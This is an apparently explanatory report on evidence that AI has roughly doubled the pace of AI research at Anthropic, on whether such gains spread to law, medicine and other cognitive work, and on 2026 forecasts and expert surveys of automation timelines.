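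The share of research led by Claude measures automation more directly, because it concerns who directs the work. It rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, though people still supervised that work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. This share alone can't explain a doubled pace. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain must therefore come from AI that helps people with research they still lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

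The least reliable figures come from asking employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic relied on such a survey, along with other internal evidence, in its February 2026 risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all of the research itself.

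In a later survey, Anthropic employees put their productivity gain from AI at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a gain that large very unlikely on one straightforward reading of the figure. On that reading, Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Employees may have been thinking only of the tasks for which they use Claude.

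By October, staff answering informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, reported an average gain of about 12-fold from the most capable internal model. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

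### Why a twelvefold gain can mean a doubled pace

If AI makes code faster to write, researchers will produce much more of it, but they will still have to decide what to test and make sense of the results. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code (Kwa, 2026). In every model, output more than doubled but rose by well under eightfold. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes longer or less useful code, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

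If research output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output 2.3-fold, and 45 times as much raises it 4.6-fold. The weights are illustrative, but with any weight below 1 for code, output grows by a smaller factor than code does.

Making researchers more productive raises the company's pace of progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, multiplying research labour by x multiplies the pace of software progress by x^0.3. If AI speeds up existing researchers instead of adding new ones, it may not increase duplicated work, so the exponent could be as high as 0.5. The table uses both exponents, assuming that software accounted for half of earlier progress and that compute contributes as much as before.

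| Gain in research labour | Overall pace with exponent 0.3 | Overall pace with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 12-fold | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Even if the twelvefold figure were correct, Anthropic's overall pace would only about double. If the figure is too high, which seems likely, these assumptions give less than a doubling. In that case, AI may account for less of the speed-up than METR thinks, or extra labour may be worth more than the simulation assumes.

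Timing adds to the gap because the twelvefold figure describes the best internal model in October 2026, while the index covers models that Anthropic developed over the preceding year with weaker assistants. If the staff estimates are partly right, the effect of the latest productivity gains should appear in models released in 2027.

### A one-off doubling or a continuing acceleration

A company's pace could double and then level off, as would happen if AI assistants had given researchers a large gain that later models barely increased. METR's data can't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. With one year of data and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it is also unclear whether the pace was still rising at the year's end.

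For someone planning a career, the doubling may matter more than any further acceleration. Suppose AI would have needed 12 more years at the old pace to be able to do most cognitive work. If the pace stays at twice the old one, it takes six years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, three times in the second, four times in the third and so on, it takes about 3.6 years. The doubling saves six years, and the further acceleration saves another 2.4. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that progress on the index carries over to other kinds of work.

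In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson's reasoning follows a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

Davidson considers the evidence for the first stage strong, since a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large increase in useful labour. The second stage is less certain. Research sped up about twofold without a shortage of compute, which is evidence against the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck. Under one such view, which assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute, software progress can at most double. If it has in fact tripled, it has already passed that limit. But compute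 could still become the limit later, and many future algorithms may work only at larger scales. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

For the third stage, Davidson points out that reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a while. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should therefore conclude that research effort has been more productive than expected. That inference is weaker if reinforcement learning was a rare opportunity that companies have now largely used up, because such an opportunity can make past returns look high while providing little evidence about the next doubling.

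Several later observations would help to distinguish a one-off doubling from a continuing acceleration, the simplest being the slope of the index. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, just as OpenAI's rose at a steady rate after its own speed-up. A second clear increase in the slope would be hard to attribute to the delayed arrival of reasoning models. Such observations would require Anthropic to keep reporting scores for unreleased models and METR to replace the benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

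Measuring how much each new model adds to research productivity would also help, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain must reach about 15% per index point for acceleration to sustain itself. Staff polls are too unreliable for this. A better test would be to compare how quickly teams using the new and old models reach the same research results with the same compute. If employees report ever larger gains but the index keeps rising at its present rate, compute or human judgement has most likely become the bottleneck.

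A rising pace would still not be conclusive while people do part of the research. Each further task that AI takes over speeds up the whole process, but this source of acceleration ends when no tasks are left. No company has yet fully automated its research and stopped adding compute, which is the situation one would need to observe to find out whether the pace would keep rising after that.

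## Whether gains in AI research spread to other cognitive work

A company could fully automate AI research and still not have a system that can run a court case or a hospital ward. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, and much of the work of lawyers, doctors and managers is not well specified. How much self-improvement brings forward the date when AI can do most cognitive work therefore depends on how much each advance in AI research improves AI at other work, and on whether that benefit shrinks as research speeds up.

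### Narrow and broad capabilities

To model whether gains in AI research spread to other cognitive work, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Better algorithms increase both, but only the narrow ones feed back into further research.

As research accelerates, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time. But each doubling may also do less for work outside AI research. Broad capabilities improve faster only if the time per doubling falls by a larger percentage than the benefit per doubling.

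In the fast case from the growth models, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so ten doublings take 35 months. If the first doubling also adds 10 points to some measure of how well AI does other professional work, the total gain from all ten depends on how quickly the gain per doubling shrinks. The numbers are illustrative.

| Fall in benefit with each doubling | Points gained in 35 months | Pace of gain in the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
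|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 65 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 45 | 0.5 times |

In the bottom row, compared with the start, algorithms end up improving 3.5 times as fast, while AI's performance in other professions improves only half as fast. The total gain could not exceed 50 points, however many doublings followed. A fall of 13% would exactly cancel the time saved.

In the equation, Cunningham and colleagues represent the change in benefit with a term they call a superelasticity. They add it to the combined strength of the feedback loops, and broad capabilities accelerate if the total exceeds 1. In this example, the loops have a combined strength of 1.2 and a 20% fall means a superelasticity of about −0.32, so the total is 0.88.

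Benchmark scores show little sign of such a weakening so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero. But benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to mark, so the benefit to other work could be shrinking without affecting the index much. The economists also call their split into two capabilities a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and software might speed up along with AI research, because results there are also easy to check, while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check.

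### Mathematics and programming

AI can improve quickly when answers are easy to check, as it has in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

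Research results followed within months. Ord recounts in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that AI systems proved a series of minor conjectures in early 2026. In May, one disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published ten proofs in mathematics and computer science in August. Its paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came out on 8 September, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each. Patel reports that the AI solved it in 88 hours.

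In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The first version was too long for anyone to read, but the computer check was enough to show that it was correct. Few other professions have a comparable way to check their work.

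Progress in programming has been less even. According to the AI companies' own reports, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. When the AI is improving a program, it gets a new score after every attempt. In debugging, it may have to work out what is wrong before it can make measurable progress.

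### Public records of discovery

Famous results don't show whether a whole field is moving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026) looked in public records for changes in the pace of discovery, including discoveries that nobody credited to AI. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

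| Record | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Flaws in Microsoft's security updates | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
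| Solutions to problems on Ben Green's list of 100 | Just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |

The security figures overstate the practical change. Known software flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%. The gap between these growth rates may narrow, because exploitation can lag discovery by months or years. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

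METR considered its evidence for mathematics weak, since AI had helped to solve only three problems from the five established lists that METR checked. The autumn's results make the evidence much stronger. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 26 years, and AI then helped to solve two more in about three months.

Paper counts are a poorer guide. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers had no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical theorems had no fewer errors.

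Most surprisingly, METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms and found that progress had not clearly sped up in any of them. They included a chess engine, a commercial optimisation program and a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI made five contributions to the language-model competition, but they account for a fairly small share of its progress. In another competition, to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with past improvements.

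Speed records are as easy to check as proofs, so easy checking can't be enough on its own to produce an acceleration. METR suggests several other reasons fields might differ. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, AI may be better suited to some problems than others, some of the records may be poor, and companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. There is some evidence of private gains. Google reported that AI made one heavily used step in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that work its model had launched and monitored made text generation over 15% more efficient. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which also makes secrecy more plausible.

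The records are also biased, because they cover only fields where a number can summarise progress. METR points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work qualitatively, so their fields have no comparable series.

### Law, medicine, management and laboratory science

In law, medicine and management, the result of a decision may come late or never become clear. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later. A doctor whose patient recovers often can't tell whether the treatment helped. A manager can't run the same year twice to compare two strategies. Laboratory scientists can test their ideas, but each test may take weeks and use expensive materials.

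Early evidence can also favour the wrong theory. In the introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets circling the sun made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older model. An automatic grader that scored predictions would have rejected the better theory. Confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer. Until then, scientists keep pursuing it through a kind of judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a training signal.

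Existing evaluations avoid the problem by testing parts of a job for which graders can agree on an answer. On GDPval, one such evaluation, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts. AI systems can also outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that they come even close to practising law. A practising lawyer also has to find out what a client wants, notice which facts are missing and live with the consequences of the advice. Even in software, changes that pass automated tests are often not good enough for a project's maintainers. The gap between measured performance and acceptable work could be wider for a treatment plan or a company merger, where there is no automated test.

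People who use AI heavily report a similar gap. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't replace a video editor. Mowshowitz calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing and, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. These are personal impressions and cover too few releases to establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if gains in problem-solving were spreading less readily to other work.

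Formal measures can't yet show whether gains in AI research are spreading to other cognitive work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures: a general index of benchmarks, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. An evaluation that followed legal or managerial decisions through to their results would take as long as those results took to appear. The lack of a measured acceleration in law and management is therefore only weak evidence that none is taking place.

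### Patel's argument from mathematics

Many people who expect rapid change think that automating AI research would soon lead to the automation of other cognitive work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that once a superhuman AI researcher exists, it can build better AI, and a system able to do all white-collar work will quickly follow. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, and AI then to overtake the best people at almost everything.

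Patel gives the fullest defence of this view. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has become extremely good at mathematical problems that someone else has clearly stated.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems, because a company can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model better.
3. AI will therefore match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
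4. Automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Step 2 depends on mathematicians and AI companies having different aims. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theories. AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel thinks AI's persistence in working through conjectures and its ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields would be far more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians. For example, before the transformer was published in 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful for handling long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

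Such a path is easier to see in hindsight, however, and small experiments would have understated the transformer's advantage. The closest public test of step 2 is the language-model training competition, where AI had contributed little by August. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years. That would make ideas much easier to try, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature.

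Step 4 depends on whether improvements in learning are general. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and these models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 may have narrow strengths, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3. If automated researchers made that much progress in one year, the resulting model should again be better at nearly everything.

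The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define what counts as improvement, and that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replied by suggesting several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. The first has tracked capability poorly, since OpenAI's scores on it hardly changed between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2. The others may test general learning well, but they all have definite answers, so a high score would not show that a model had become a better doctor or manager.

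### What proof leaves out

Ord argues that even complete automation of proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics to people, including choosing questions and inventing new fields. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra in the past 40 years, and each time mathematicians moved on to more interesting work.

Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by working through them one by one. In a sense, a yes-or-no question already contains all the information in its answer except for one bit, the yes or no. Ord therefore thinks finding the right question can be at least half the work.

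New fields can be rarer still. Someone could have explained the main ideas behind curved spaces and higher dimensions to Euclid in an afternoon, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can make such advances, and notes that without a good measure of success there is no good training signal. But Ord also allows that AI may acquire these abilities, perhaps very quickly.

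Ord wrote before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but both proofs answered questions that people had asked long before. In one of Anthropic's attempts on the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member who was not a mathematician set the goal and left the mathematics to Claude, but METR cautions that such accounts can hide the expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and checking results.

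Patel counters that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. That is a good reply if the issue is how much AI can do in AI research, where people have already supplied many goals. Some evidence also suggests that AI's judgement in this field is improving. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. In other tests, however, AI performed close to chance when choosing between research proposals.

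The reply is weaker for other professions, where much of the job is working out what the problem is. A patient may arrive with a vague pain, for example, and a client may ask for the wrong contract. Ord's argument is about mathematics, but it may matter more for whether gains spread beyond AI research than for whether AI research speeds up.

### Data that faster algorithms don't supply

Reed argues that AI can't become good at most things without practising them, and that AI companies lack the records it would need for practice. Programming is an exception because the internet is full of finished code for models to learn from, whereas most jobs have only descriptions and advice. Claude, for instance, can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares the current state of most other work to what AI programming would be like if the internet had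 never existed.

Gains in AI research could spread to other cognitive work if they let AI learn from far fewer examples. People show that this is possible. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. Cunningham and colleagues think that even an AI skilled only at AI research might discover algorithms that learn this efficiently while in use, which would quickly extend its progress to other fields. Reed objects that efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant data at all, and that automated researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was better without varied, real problems to test them on. Patel's unfamiliar video games would be a partial substitute for those problems, since they test how fast a system learns something new, though not how well it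 learns a profession.

Companies can also build simulated workplaces. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described suppliers that already make environments where models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This works for skills with a recognisable right answer. A customer's reaction to a new product is much harder to simulate. Reed thinks this is because the information doesn't exist until real customers make their choices.

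In that 2025 essay, Patel took the need for so much special training as a sign that AI did not yet learn as people do. Some people replied that companies only had to train an automated AI researcher this way, which would then work out how AI could learn from experience. Patel compared this to a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Less than a year later, progress in mathematics had done much to change Patel's mind. But training on checkable answers should work best in mathematics, so success there doesn't remove the earlier doubt.

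In an experiment by Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But the comparison used public pretraining datasets, and companies often teach models practical skills at a later stage. Reed describes a supplier where one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix a single weakness in a model.

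Gains could still spread if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that models already generalise in this way. Mowshowitz (2026) mostly agrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, but says they do less well outside the tasks they trained on. Many jobs that are hard to check as a whole also consist of parts that are easier to check. Reed is less convinced, because companies had relied heavily on training with checkable tasks for more than a year without clearly showing that it generalises.

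The Mathematical Olympiad is one past test of whether gains in one field spread to others. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected gold to be just another benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel says this turned out to be correct, though AI has improved in general since then. So skills do carry over, but not enough that success in one hard field brings success in all the others. Every row of the table above is consistent with that record, and choosing between them would require comparing successive models' gains on easily checked tasks with their gains on work that experienced professionals judge over months.

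If Reed is right about data, the date when AI becomes capable of most cognitive work depends on deployment, because AI would have to work in law firms, hospitals and factories before it could become expert there. Slow adoption by employers would then delay AI's capabilities as well as its use. More efficient learning would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Human trainees also need real cases, but a few years of them are enough. An AI system that learned as efficiently could train with a handful of willing employers, and its copies would all start with that experience.

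## Forecasts and expert surveys

Forecasters who estimate when cognitive work will be automated have to judge how fast AI research will go, how far its gains will spread and how employers will respond. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of this century. Some of that range reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people are predicting different events. Some forecasts concern automated AI research, others concern AI that could do most cognitive tasks, and a few concern AI that has taken over most jobs.

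### Which milestone the date belongs to

The earliest dates tend to be for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, updated its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. This is close to what Ajeya Cotra calls parity, when people might still add something. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February, gives a later date for a milestone that sounds stricter.

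Lifland and colleagues define "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gave 2050 as the date for AI that meets a somewhat lower standard.

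Dated forecasts of actual job losses are rarer. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, Kokotajlo expects mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a forecast that gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, and then an even chance that it would actually be doing half of them within ten years. The first estimate concerns only what AI could do, so quoting it alone could make the forecast seem to predict that office work will end almost at once.

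| Milestone | Forecast | Made in | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | METR's simple model | February 2026 | About 2032 |
| Automated AI research | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI able to do most cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI able to do most cognitive tasks | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens this century |
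| AI able to do most cognitive tasks | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Mass unemployment begins | Kokotajlo, in Sözcü | October 2026 | 2028–2030 |

Small changes in wording can also move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, and both questions were about what would be feasible, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that the answers changed a great deal depending on whether the survey named a year and asked for a probability or named a probability and asked for a year. Many respondents had probably never worked out a view that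 would stay the same however the question was asked.

### The panel that said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel's members as more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, together with 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 members completed both it and the first round in 2025.

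The question defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the professional performs.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

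Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. When asked when this would happen if it happened this century, the experts gave a median answer of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Without the assumption that it happens this century, the panel's median is therefore later than the 2050 that people usually quote.

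When a question has no official answer, a survey can ask what a panel will agree on, but the forecasts then also depend on how panellists expect their colleagues to judge the event. For example, they may expect their colleagues to be slow to concede that AGI has arrived. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic pointed out an error in how it had presented one of them.

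The AI Futures Project's date is some twenty years earlier than this panel's, even though its milestone sets a higher bar, covering top experts and virtually all tasks. Different milestones therefore can't explain the gap. Two other differences might account for several years of it. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel had to allow for wars, regulation and financial crises. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn, when AI solved famous mathematical problems and METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic. Most of the gap is probably a disagreement about AI itself.

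Experts within the panel also disagree widely. In a paper on the panel's first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which can be seen from a single median. Opinions had also begun to shift by spring 2026, when 53% of experts thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would matter about as much as electricity or other "technologies of the century", up from 38% nine months earlier.

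### Forecasts about the feedback itself

In most surveys, respondents estimate when a milestone will arrive and decide for themselves how much self-improvement will contribute. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked about self-improvement directly. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

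The unit of progress was effective compute, which combines gains from hardware and algorithms. It measures how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then estimated how various test results would change those numbers. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so the superforecasters would nearly agree with the experts. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group's forecast would change much, because many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could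 replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Experts and superforecasters would still disagree widely about the consequences of acceleration even if they agreed it would happen. The participants considered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Supposing that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, didn't close the gap. The written comments suggest this was because experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly. The study therefore doesn't estimate the time between automated research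 and general expertise, and many of its experts treated the two as nearly the same event.

A few different answers could have changed the medians substantially, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The events of 2026 haven't settled the main question, since a positive answer requires a tripled pace for two years and METR has found a roughly doubled pace for one year at one company.

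*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would first become very good at programming, then take over parts of AI research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects.

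The researchers disagreed beyond that point. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limits on compute, but only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but have trouble telling good ones from bad, which fits the results of the later tests of research taste.

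Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Others replied that people who already believe in automated research choose to work at these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are better evidence of the range of arguments than of the field's overall opinion.

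### From automated research to general expertise

For people outside AI research, the important interval is between AI that can take over AI research and AI that can match experts in other fields. In 2023, Davidson made an early estimate of a similar interval, from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. The central estimate was about three years.

Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Automating each task speeds up research, which brings the next task within reach sooner. The estimate therefore includes this feedback even while people still do most of the work. It also depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%, which nobody could measure in 2023.

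The AI Futures Project's model starts later and uses three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends when a company would rather do without its human software engineers than without AI for coding.
2. AI acquires research taste. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher.
3. AI improves itself without needing human researchers, passes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and eventually reaches superintelligence. In the model, that means an AI as far above the best people as twice the distance between them and the median professional.

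The AI Futures Project originally dated the first stage by extending METR's time horizons, which made the result very sensitive to a guess about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing this guess could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the project added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding.

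The coding method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI had doubled the speed of coding, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that coding would be automated at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, it would take 15 months. If it doubled every five months but coding were currently only 1.2 times as fast as without AI, it would take 33 months. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs to all of them.

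Estimates of the later stages vary more. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. The model's estimates were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. According to an earlier note from the AI Futures Project, the same interval is one year with Kokotajlo's settings. Using Lifland's value for just one setting, the speed at which AI's research taste improves, lengthens it to 1.75 years.

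The August version also allows for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which Ord calls generation time. Including this delay makes the fastest outcomes less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model might still be missing similar delays, and in a quarter of the simulations set a minimum of six months between automated coding and general expertise.

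For the latest version, in November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings, which they calculated to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In these simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring them also to match a weaker effect in May moved the date back.

Lifland and colleagues also did a simpler calculation, extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste at a constant rate, and got July or September 2027. Further self-improvement therefore brings their forecast forward by about half a year at most, and part of that difference comes from the full model's higher estimate of AI's present taste. Most of the change in their forecast comes from the pace that AI progress has already reached.

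That estimate of present taste may be too high. In the median simulation, AI's taste in September 2026 equalled that of a typical researcher at an AI company. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project took into account, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked. But it scored close to chance in *TASTE*, where it had to choose between research proposals. If AI is further behind people in taste than the forecasting model assumes, both calculations give dates that are too early.

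Forecasts of the remaining step, from automating AI research to automating everything else, are even less well supported. Lifland and colleagues call the superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance by the end of that year. Suppose the first has a 70% chance and the second 50%, and general expertise never comes before automated research. General expertise must then follow within months in about five-sevenths of the cases where research is automated in 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that in the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for general expertise was November 2028, a month before the median for automated research.

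| Forecast | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
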